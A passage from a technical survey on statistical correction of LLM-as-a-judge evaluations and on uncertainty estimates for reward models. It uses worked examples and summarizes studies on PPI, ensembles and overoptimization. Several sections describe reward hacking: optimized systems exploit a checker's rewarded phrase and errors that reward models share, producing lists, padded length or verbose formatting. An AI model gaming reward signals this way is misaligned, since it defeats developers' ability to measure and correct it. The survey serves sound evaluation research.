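The first term is 0.78 × 0.22/1,000, or about 0.0002. For the second, the difference $s - \tilde s$ is 1 for three answers, −1 for two and 0 for the other 35, so its variance is 0.124, which divided by 40 is 0.0031. The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 0.057, so the 95% margin is about 11 points either way. The estimate from the 40 labels alone is 80%, with a margin of about 12 points.

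A thousand extra verdicts narrow the margin of error by only about one point, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's error on the 40 labelled answers. More unlabelled answers can't reduce that uncertainty. If the judge is bad, plain PPI gives a wider margin than using the trusted labels alone. If the verdicts were coin flips, the margin would grow to about 20 points.

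A refinement called PPI++ prevents this, at least in large samples, by mixing the PPI estimate with the average of the labels alone. The weight on PPI is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,\tilde s)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}$$

It is near 0 for an uninformative judge and near 1 for an accurate one. In the example it is 0.58, which gives an estimate of 80.3% and a margin of 9.8 points. A more intuitive method starts from the labelled answers. The judge accepted 31 of them, of which 29 (93.5%) were good, and rejected 9, of which 3 were good. Applying these rates to the accepted and rejected answers in the pool also gives 80.3%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two methods are equivalent in large samples for yes-or-no verdicts, and that no other standard estimator has a smaller variance.

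The Rogan-Gladen estimator, an older method from medical testing, uses the judge's error rates to correct the share of accepted answers. It subtracts the false-positive rate from that share and divides by J, which here gives (0.78 − 0.25)/0.656, or 80.8%. The margin is about 16 points, wider than without the judge, because dividing by J magnifies every error in the estimated rates, and the false-positive rate was estimated from only 8 bad answers.

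| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 78.0% | 2.6, ignoring the judge's bias |
| 40 labels alone | 80.0% | 12.4 |
| PPI | 80.5% | 11.2 |
| PPI++ | 80.3% | 9.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 80.8% | 15.8 |

### PPI with few labels

These margins rely on large-sample formulas, and PPI++ estimates its weight from the same 40 labels it uses for the correction, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. Researchers disagree about how few labels are enough.

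Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 items, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had labels. Their judges correctly classified 60% to 80% of the good items and 60% to 80% of the bad ones. Even with about 20 labels, PPI and PPI++ intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. The Rogan-Gladen estimate was noticeably biased with 20 labels, and with the weakest judges its intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

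Chen and colleagues then used votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. They kept 10% of the human votes as labels, used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge, and repeated the analysis on 1,000 random splits. For some pairs, the judge's uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time in every case, and were 27 to 30 points wide. The textbook formula would give intervals of only about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human votes alone. The correction removed the bias, but these weak judges don't seem to have added any precision.

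Arawjo cites a study by Eyre and Madras in which PPI with very few labels sometimes did worse than using the labels alone. A likely cause is that the weight $\lambda$ is noisy when labels are scarce. Arawjo's version of PPI++ pulls $\lambda$ towards a more stable value and accounts for the uncertainty in $\lambda$. With a strong judge, these changes make real differences slightly harder to detect.

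In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept some bias to reduce variance. They find the system quality, true-positive rate and false-positive rate that together best explain the labelled and unlabelled data. But they restrict each of the two rates to a range, based on the labels, that has a 75% probability of containing it. For the example judge's false-positive rate, the range would be roughly 0.14 to 0.47.

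The method reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 9% compared with alternatives that treat all outputs alike. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence did up to about 30% better than its strongest competitor, and the largest gains came with few labels. But the limits come from those few labels, so an unlucky sample can produce limits that exclude the true error rates.

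### False findings despite high agreement

Many researchers report a high kappa and then analyse the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo's September 2026 study tested this practice in simulations where the compared systems were equally good but the judge's errors could favour one of them. A test at the usual 5% level should then show a difference in 5% of cases.

With ratings from 1 to 5, false findings were most common at a weighted kappa between 0.80 and 0.90, which is usually called "almost perfect" agreement. The rate returned to 5% only above 0.99. (Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.) With continuous scores, false findings became more common as the correlation increased. With yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 the test still found a false difference about 37% of the time.

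Reducing the noise in a judge's scores can make its bias easier to detect. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds 0.15 to every score for one of two equally good systems. With 500 outputs per system and scores that correlate with quality at 0.55, a standard test wrongly finds a difference about 26% of the time. If the bias stays the same but the noise shrinks until the correlation is 0.96, the test finds one about 62% of the time. In Arawjo's control runs, where the judge had no bias, the rate of false findings stayed at 5% at every level of agreement.

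Arawjo also demonstrated the problem on 860 real essays by students learning English. Six LLMs graded the essays, and the average of their grades served as the judge. On a random sample of 30 essays for each of four topics, the judge's kappa with trained human raters was 0.66. A standard test on the judge's grades found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human ratings of all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judge had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06.

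After correction with PPI, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected analysis found a significant difference in 3.7% of cases, the same rate as with human labels alone. Arawjo picked these topics because their human ratings were nearly equal, so the example shows that such false findings can happen, but not how often.

Bias can also hide a real improvement. In a constructed example, a new prompt improved a system's writing by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter, and the judge gave longer texts higher scores. The judge's scores showed no improvement (−0.08 points), even though its agreement with human labels was high (0.83, where 1 is perfect). With 15 labels for each version, PPI estimated a gain of 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32), and it did so without using any information about what caused the judge's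 bias.

To make these corrections routine, Arawjo built evalstats, an open-source Python package with PPI versions of nine common statistical tests. Arawjo ran each test 200 times on each of 2,046 simulated scenarios with no true difference, varying the judge's bias and noise, the number of labels and the type of score. False findings stayed near 5% when the items to label were chosen at random. Random selection is essential, and results got worse in simulations without it.

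The package reports no PPI results with fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system or condition. The minimum of 15 is a judgement call, based loosely on the simulations and on Eyre and Madras. If the judge matches all 30 labels, PPI calculates its results as if the judge never made errors, although 30 labels are too few to establish that. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per condition, one false positive and one false negative.

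### How many labels a judge can replace

The value of a judge for estimating an average depends on $\rho^2$, the square of its correlation with the labels. Arawjo expresses this value as an effective number of labels:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

In this formula, $N$ counts all items, labelled or not. The example judge has a $\rho^2$ of 0.395, so its 40 labels and 1,000 unlabelled verdicts are worth about 64 labels. A million unlabelled verdicts would raise this only to 66.

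As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4. In the simulations, adding a judge at that level was equivalent to having about 1.57 times as many labels on average, and at least 1.36 times as many. Arawjo advises against using a judge below 0.2, where the gain could be as small as 6%. The 0.4 and 0.2 thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. The gain also depends on the amount of data. With 30 labels among 300 judged items, a $\rho^2$ of 0.4 adds the equivalent of only 17 labels, which may not justify the effort of building a judge.

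Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by only a limited amount when it is no better than the system it evaluates. They first prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method has lower variance than optimally weighted PPI++ unless it also models how errors vary from prompt to prompt. The judge can therefore multiply the effective number of labels by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$, however many outputs it scores.

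They then work out how large $\rho^2$ can be when the judge's agreement with the labels is at least 50% but no higher than $b$, the share of good outputs. If 90 of a system's 100 outputs are good and the judge agrees with 90 of the labels, it makes 10 mistakes. The most informative judge of this kind rejects all 10 bad outputs and also 10 good ones, so only half of its rejections are correct. Its $\rho^2$ is 0.44, which multiplies the value of the labels by 1.8.

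The general argument replaces each verdict with the probability $r$ that an output with that verdict is good. In this example $r$ is 1 for accepted outputs and 0.5 for rejected ones. The average squared error of such a prediction is $r(1-r)$, and the average probability it gives to the wrong outcome is $2r(1-r)$, which is exactly twice as much. Dorner and colleagues prove that this second quantity, averaged over all outputs, is at least $1-b$ when the judge is no better than the system. The squared error is therefore at least $(1-b)/2$. The labels themselves have variance $b(1-b)$, so

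$$\rho^2 \le 1 - \frac{(1-b)/2}{b(1-b)} = 1 - \frac{1}{2b} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

The judge can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. The exact limit is a reduction by a factor of $2b$, where $b$ is the system's accuracy, so for a system that is right 80% of the time the factor is at most 1.6.

In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, the factor usually stayed well below two on MMLU and came close to two for some models on a chatbot benchmark. It exceeded two when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. The factor rose when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and it then slightly exceeded two for Llama-3 70B as well. Arawjo's simulations include factors of about 2.3, which doesn't contradict the theorem because they assume a $\rho^2$ of 0.6.

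The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, since the judge can then be more accurate than the system. It doesn't apply to the 40-label example either, because the judge agrees with 87.5% of the labels and only 80% of the answers are good. But it can start to apply as the system improves. If optimization raised the share of good answers to 90% while the judge's agreement stayed at 87.5%, the judge could at most double the value of new labels.

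### Outputs that optimization finds

All of these results apply to outputs like those the developer labelled. A judge's bias can differ between systems even without optimization. On Chatbot Arena, the uncorrected intervals from GPT-5.2's judgments almost always contained Claude Opus 4's true win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but never contained Claude's win rate against Qwen3-235B. Chen and colleagues also estimated GPT-4o-mini's J as 0.43 for one pair of systems and 0.14 for another, but they had only about 50 labels per pair, so chance could explain much of the gap.

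Optimization makes this worse because it selects for outputs that score well. Suppose the developer trains the system until the judge accepts 90% of its answers. With the old correction of 2.5 points, the estimate would be 92.5%. But if the developer labelled 40 of the new answers and found that the judge accepted 36 when only 30 were good, the correction would be −15 points and the estimate 75%, lower than before training. The developer can't detect this drop from the old labels, because they were for a different system's answers.

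A random sample of outputs can miss a rare fault that becomes common once the signal is optimized. Suppose 1% of a system's outputs contain a phrase that a reward model overrates so much that they always rank first. A random sample of 40 outputs has a 67% chance of containing none of them. If the developer then picks the highest-scoring of 100 responses to each prompt, about 63% of the selected responses will contain the phrase, because that is the chance that at least one of the 100 has it.

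High correlation doesn't rule this out. In the experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the faulty checker that rewarded "reason step by" accepted every correct answer. About a fifth of the starting outputs were correct, and at most 12.8% were wrong answers with the phrase. The checker's $\rho^2$ with the exact checker must therefore have been at least 0.51, which is above Arawjo's threshold of 0.4. That threshold is meant for judging whether a checker helps to estimate the average quality of a fixed system. This one would have helped, but training against it still ruined the model.

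### Benchmark accuracy and the trained system

Benchmarks for reward models usually report pairwise accuracy on a fixed set of responses, and developers often use these figures to choose a reward model for training. Pairwise accuracy gives every pair the same weight, but optimization depends mainly on the responses with the highest scores. For example, ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs. A reward model that ranks nine of the responses correctly but puts the worst one at the top gets 36 pairs right, an accuracy of 80%. Best-of-10 selection with this model returns the worst response. Another model with the same accuracy could make its nine mistakes among the poorer responses and still return the best one.

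Pairwise accuracy also ignores the variance of the rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that this variance correlated with the gain from training. Dividing all rewards by 100 leaves the accuracy unchanged but almost removes the variance, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards, as GRPO usually does.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. The least accurate judges did harm in one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, but high accuracy didn't guarantee a good trained system, since some accurate reward models in *RewardBench 2* lagged in reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore reasonably use benchmark accuracy to discard weak reward models, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two that differ by a few points. A short trial run gives more direct evidence. The developer optimizes a little against each candidate, draws new outputs from the resulting systems,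 and labels a random sample of them.

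## Uncertainty estimates from reward models

Checking a signal against trusted labels shows how often it is wrong, but not which of its scores for unlabeled outputs are wrong. An uncertainty estimate gives each score its own margin of error. A reward model can produce these estimates as it scores, without further trusted labels, so every output during optimization can have one. The developer can then rely less on scores with wide margins, but this helps only if the margins are wide where the scores are wrong.

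The methods in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison by researchers at ETH Zurich, all have the same form. Each predicts a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$ for an output, and the interval for the reward is

$$r \pm \beta u$$

The developer sets $\beta$, and a larger value gives wider intervals. Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, both with $u = 0.25$. Their intervals run from 0.5 to 1.5 and from −0.5 to 0.5, so the true difference could be anything from 0 to 2. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the chance that an annotator prefers the first answer is then between 50% and 88%, with a best estimate of 73%.

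### Missing data and disagreement between people

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data, and more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels, such as disagreement between annotators, and collecting more labels does not remove it.

Suppose several reward models each predict the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B. For one pair of answers, every model predicts 50%. For another pair, half the models predict 90% and half predict 10%. The average prediction is 50% both times, but a standard formula separates the two cases:

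$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_\theta) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the annotator prefers A and 0 otherwise, and $p_\theta$ is the prediction of the model with parameters $\theta$. The first term is the epistemic part and the second is the aleatoric part. The total is 0.25 for both pairs. For the first pair all of it is aleatoric, because the models agree that people are evenly split. For the second, 0.16 is epistemic and 0.09 is aleatoric, so labelling more comparisons of that kind would show which models are right.

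A 50% prediction from a single reward model could mean either a tie between two answers or a lack of relevant training data. The standard model assumes that each answer has one fixed reward, and that all disagreement between people comes from randomness in choosing between two answers. Under that assumption, uncertainty about the reward itself is entirely epistemic.

### How the methods produce an estimate

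An ensemble is a group of reward models that differ only in some random choice. The developer trains $K$ models on the same comparisons, each from different random starting values, and scores every output with all of them. The mean of the scores is $r$, and their standard deviation is $u$:

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - r)^2}$$

Training $K$ full models takes a lot of compute, so *RewardUQ* tests alternatives that take less. One trains 20 small networks on top of a single fixed pretrained model. Another trains eight LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added inside the model. A third, Monte Carlo dropout, scores each output 20 times with one model, randomly switching off different parts of it each time.

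Preference training depends only on differences between rewards, so the models in an ensemble can agree completely about a preference yet give scores with a large standard deviation. For example, one model might score a pair of answers 1 and 0 while another scores them 11 and 10. To prevent this, the researchers add a training term that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

The Laplace approximation needs only one model. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, a fixed language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers $z$, called an embedding, and the reward is a weighted sum, $\theta^\top z$. The developer finds the best-fitting weights and then measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from them. If it worsens slowly in some direction, the data say little about that direction, and many different weights remain plausible. The method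 approximates the plausible weights with a bell curve around the best fit, which gives

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum w\,(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top$$

The sum runs over the training comparisons, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the prior favours small weights. The factor $w$ gives more influence to close comparisons, but the researchers set it to 1 to save computation.

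For example, suppose an embedding has just two numbers and $\lambda$ is 1. In 99 training comparisons, the answers differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. An output with embedding (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1, while one with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, because the compared answers never differed in the second number. With $w$ set to 1, $H$ depends on which comparisons the developer collected but not on which answers the annotators chose, so the uncertainty would be the same if they had chosen at random.

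Mean-variance models estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The network outputs a mean reward and a variance for each answer, and training treats the reward as a random draw from a bell curve with that mean and variance. A larger variance moves the predicted preference closer to 50%. A single comparison can't separate the mean from the variance, because a difference of 2 between the means with a combined variance of about 7.6 predicts roughly the same 73% preference as a difference of 1 with no variance. The network has to infer the variance from patterns across many comparisons. It can still output a small variance for an unfamiliar kind of answer. *RewardUQ* describes these models but doesn't include them in its comparison.

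### Turning uncertainty into a cautious score

Developers can use uncertainty estimates to subtract a penalty from uncertain scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested two cautious ways to combine the scores from an ensemble. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score that any member gives. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean score. Other researchers subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead, which gives the lower end of the interval $r \pm \beta u$.

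Suppose an ensemble of five reward models scores two answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 3.8, 0.0 | 3.2, 2.8, 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 |
| Mean | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation, $u$ | 1.80 | 0.16 |
| Mean minus $u$ | 1.40 | 2.84 |
| Lowest score | 0.0 | 2.8 |

A has the higher mean score, but the penalty reverses the order for any $\beta$ above about 0.12, as does ranking by the lowest score. The penalty prevents a mistake if the fifth model has detected a real fault in A, but if that model is wrong, it rejects an answer that deserved a score of about 4.

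Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from a single formula. Imagine an opponent who can change the weight on each ensemble member to make the average score as low as possible, but pays a cost for moving away from equal weights. The lowest total the opponent can reach is

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-r_k/\tau}\Big)$$

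where $p$ gives every member equal weight, $Q$ is the opponent's choice of weights, and $\tau$ is the price of changing them. If changes are very expensive, the result is the mean. If they are nearly free, all the weight goes to the lowest score. For answer A with $\tau = 1$, the fifth model gets 93% of the weight, and the cautious score is 1.54.

When the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$, which is the objective used in uncertainty-weighted optimization. For answer A, this gives 1.59 at $\tau = 1$, close to the exact value. At $\tau = 0.25$, it gives −3.25, even though the exact formula gives 0.40 and no model scored the answer below 0. A heavy variance penalty can therefore produce a lower score than any model in the ensemble gave.

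Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\tau$ equal to the KL penalty coefficient already used in training, so that developers don't have to tune the variance penalty separately. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, that would mean multiplying the variance by 50. In some runs, Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of that size but multiplied the variance by only 0.1. Hahami and colleagues' argument for their default is purely theoretical, and they allow the two coefficients to differ. They also show that uncertainty alone doesn't justify subtracting the variance term, since a different derivation, which averages over the possible rewards without an opponent, adds it.

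The size of the penalty is also uncertain in a small ensemble. With five members and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of about 71%. Reducing this error to 20% would take 51 members.

Developers can also discard outputs whose uncertainty exceeds a limit, or give them less influence on training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the case for reducing their influence with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A reward model gave 8 points to a concise, useful response and 20 to a long one full of bold text and buzzwords. The average for the group was 9. GRPO's usual rescaling turned the 8 into −0.15 and the 20 into +1.66, so training would discourage the useful response.

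Their remedy multiplies each rescaled reward by

$$\frac{S}{S + N_i}$$

where $N_i$ is the noise variance for response $i$, calculated from the width of its interval, and $S$ is the variance of the group's rewards after subtracting the average noise. It also rescales by $\sqrt{S}$ instead of the ordinary standard deviation. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the long response and 1 for each of the others. The long response's +1.66 falls to about +0.40. But the useful response gets about −0.22, slightly worse than before, because the method still subtracts the ordinary group average, which the long response has inflated.

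### Testing the estimates on fixed comparisons

Developers need comparisons with known preferences to test an uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the reward intervals for the two answers don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons where the prediction is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share where it is confident and wrong. A useful estimate has a high confident-true rate and a low confident-false rate.

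Suppose a reward model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and is confident about 40 of those, as well as about 4 of the 20 pairs it gets wrong. It is confident in 50% of its correct predictions and 20% of its wrong ones. The difference, 0.30, is similar to Youden's J, with confidence as the signal and correctness as the truth. This difference ignores how often the model is right, so the researchers rank methods by a score that also takes account of accuracy, $a$:

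$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{CT}}{a + \alpha(1-a)} - \frac{\mathrm{CF}}{(1-a) + \alpha a}$$

CT and CF are the confident-true and confident-false rates. With $\alpha = 0$, the score is the difference of 0.30, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is CT minus CF. The researchers chose $\alpha = 0.2$, which gives 0.37 in this example.

They also measured calibration. The expected calibration error groups predictions by their stated probability and compares each group's average probability with how often its predictions came true. If a model predicts preferences with 90% probability and is right 80% of the time, that group has an error of 10 percentage points. A second measure applies to the ends of the intervals and counts only violations, such as a true frequency above the upper bound. The true frequency never falls outside very wide intervals, so a method that produces them can do well on this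 measure without being useful, with a confident-true rate close to zero.

The researchers trained reward models on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested them on the established RewardBench benchmark. Some of the reward models started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

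The Laplace approximation ranked highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the underlying model fixed improved considerably when that model was already a reward model. When it was a general language model, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, which adjust the model itself.

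Larger models brought diminishing returns, because confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose. The expected calibration error was typically below 0.10 and the error of the bounds below 0.04, but the error of the bounds rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the general 32-billion-parameter model. Small models mostly predicted preferences near 50% and were slightly overconfident in their other predictions.

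The choice of $\beta$ may also have affected the ranking. The researchers set it to 2 for the small networks and dropout but to 0.5 for the Laplace approximation, and a different $\beta$ would change which intervals overlap. They left out reinforcement learning to keep its complications separate from the quality of the estimates. Their results therefore show how well the methods identify unreliable scores on a fixed benchmark, but not whether using the estimates in training would produce a better system.

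### Ensembles under optimization

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic tests of ensembles during optimization in 2023. They used the same design as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective. This model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and they trained five much smaller reward models on the labels, usually with 44 million parameters each. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people.

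They then applied best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With clean labels, combining the scores by the mean, the lowest score or the variance penalty ended about 30% above the average single reward model. With noisy labels the improvement was about 75%, although the paper's abstract gives 70%. These percentages are a rough guide because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. The lowest score and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

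In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without visibly reducing the true reward. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final true reward. Ensembles of four or five reward models were enough to get most of the benefit.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They studied three tasks. Two used human preferences, for summarizing Reddit posts and for answering as a helpful assistant, and the third rewarded summaries for being factually consistent with their source. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds, which gave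 25 reward models per task and size. They could then compare ensembles built from one pretrained model with ensembles in which each member came from a different one.

At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the reward models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. The researchers used a single reward model and two types of ensemble to pick the best of 64 summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with ordinary outputs of the starting system. Summaries chosen by the single model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretrained model and 90.0% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

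These figures are for ensembles that used the plain mean. Subtracting the standard deviation gave 89.5% for the separately pretrained models, and using the lowest score gave 88.3%. With the smallest reward models, subtracting the standard deviation improved the result from 72.1% to 73.1%. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from averaging different models, which doesn't require an uncertainty estimate.

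In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced overoptimization without preventing it. The following figures are for the assistant task with the smallest reward models, combined by their mean. They show the larger reward model's score after training with two strengths of KL penalty:

| Reward used in training | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Ensemble, shared pretrained model | 1.50 | 0.04 |
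| Ensemble, separate pretrained models | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Weakening the penalty allowed more optimization, and the score fell in all three cases. It fell least for ensembles of separately pretrained models, and with larger reward models, the score for those ensembles did not fall.

The choice of labels may partly explain why the two studies differ. Coste and colleagues added only random label errors. Human preferences can also contain systematic errors, such as a slight bias toward longer summaries, and every member of an ensemble can learn those.

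### Methods from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods adjust the strength of optimization for each response according to how uncertain its reward is. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) multiply the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model by the variance of each response's reward across reward models. The system can then change freely where the reward models agree but must stay close to its starting behaviour where they disagree. To motivate the method, they trained ten reward models with identical data and settings and found that the models' scores for one answer about the creators of Superman varied widely.

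In a simulation with three possible responses, the worst response had by far the least certain reward. In this simulation, 39% of the time, optimizing the estimated rewards did worse than choosing at random. Taking the variance into account reduced this to 0.15%. In a simplified setting, this method is also provably never more likely than the ordinary one to do worse than the starting model. The proof assumes that the reward errors are independent between responses and average zero.

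They then trained 80 systems with each method for several pairings of language model and reward source. The true rewards of the variance-aware systems varied less between runs. One pairing used an ensemble of ten reward models, and a separate reward model to supply the true reward. In the others, a language model gave each response a range of scores, and the researchers treated the middle of that range as the true reward. Those estimates were therefore centred on the true reward, so these pairings couldn't include an error that affects every estimate in the same way.

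Pan and colleagues get their intervals from a reward model that predicts a series of quantiles, values that the true reward should fall below with stated probabilities. For each response in a held-out calibration set, they count how many neighbouring bands between quantiles are needed to include the known reward. They choose the number that covers 90% of the set, and the interval for a new response is the narrowest run of that many bands. This technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees at least 90% coverage on average if new responses come from the same source as the calibration set. Optimization changes the responses, so the guarantee no longer holds during training, and they acknowledge that a severe change could make the intervals unreliable.

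According to the paper's abstract, the method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments measure only predictions on fixed datasets. For each method, the researchers selected the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in true ratings the method's predictions explained. On three datasets, the new method explained 54%, 79% and 98.5%, compared with 53%, 77% and 95.5% for the best alternatives. Choosing half the responses at random gave 36%, 56% and 85%. These results support using the intervals to filter responses similar to those in the datasets. The paper leaves broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

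*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines both kinds of uncertainty by reducing the value of an action when members of an ensemble or annotators disagree about it. The method cut reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds, and Singha also tested it on simulated walking and hopping robots. The annotators were simulated, and none of the tests involved language models. The method assumes that the reward can be far from the truth only where uncertainty is high.

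### Errors that ensemble members share

That assumption fails when all the reward models make the same mistake. Suppose each of five models has an error with variance 1 on some output, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. On average, the variance among their scores is $1-\rho$, and the error of their mean has variance

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{5}$$

With independent errors, the scores typically differ by about 1, and the mean is typically wrong by 0.45. With a correlation of 0.8, the scores typically differ by 0.45, but the mean is typically wrong by 0.92. The estimate therefore looks more certain, although its error has roughly doubled. Adding more members barely helps, because at this correlation the typical error of the mean can't fall below 0.89.

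Suppose the earlier example has a third answer, C, a neatly formatted list that doesn't address the question, and the five models score it 4.1, 4.0, 4.2, 3.9 and 4.0. Its mean is 4.04, its standard deviation is 0.11 and its lowest score is 3.9. The mean, the penalized mean and the lowest score all rank C first. A penalty on disagreement can even favor such outputs, because it lowers the scores of outputs the models disagree on.

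Eisenstein and colleagues found several cases like this after reinforcement learning, even with separately pretrained reward models:

- In the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data. After training against the ensemble, about half of the system's responses were lists.
- In the Reddit task, summaries became twice as long, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the post also doubled. Annotators had only slightly favoured length and copying.
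- In the factual-consistency task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

In these cases the ensemble's members rewarded the same features, so their disagreement didn't reveal the problem. The researchers cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can push outputs into regions where every model extrapolates in the same wrong direction. The researchers expect the same problem with Monte Carlo dropout. The uncertainty from a Laplace approximation does grow as embeddings move in directions that the training comparisons didn't cover, but *RewardUQ* didn't test this on optimized outputs.

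Changing the pretraining seed makes reward models' errors only partly less similar. In one test on Reddit summaries, one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, and other reward models then scored its choices. By its own scores, selection raised the average reward from 0.67 to 2.88. Reward models built on the same pretrained model gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, and those built on other pretrained models gave them 2.35. The models built on the same pretrained model therefore revealed less than half as much overestimation as the others. Even 2.35 may be too high, because all the models had the same architecture, the same source of pretraining text and the same human comparisons.

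Rising disagreement among reward models can still be a useful warning. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less on how to rank responses as reinforcement learning progressed, especially when the reward models were built from different pretrained models. In the noisy-label runs of Coste and colleagues, the variance among scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when the system optimized the mean score. With a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. But the penalty trains the system to favour outputs on which the models agree. Low variance is then weaker evidence that the scores are right, because the system may have found errors that the models share.

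The same problem affects any reward model that developers use to check the result. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their reinforcement learning runs with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. They found more overoptimization when the judge was instead a language model that had not been trained on those data. They had found the excess of lists more simply, by comparing the share of responses formatted as lists before and after training. This method needs no trusted labels, but someone has to think of which feature to count.

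## Consistency tests for judges and annotators

A consistency test compares verdicts that ought to match, such as two verdicts on the same pair of answers. It needs no trusted labels, so a developer can run it on thousands of outputs at any stage of optimization. Six such tests are common:

| Test | Input | Statistic | Fault it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same item, judged several times | Share of verdicts that match | Random error |
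| Order swap | Two answers, shown in both orders | Share of pairs where the verdict changes | Position bias |
| Rewording | The same item, with small edits to the judge's prompt | Change in the scores between versions | Sensitivity to irrelevant wording |
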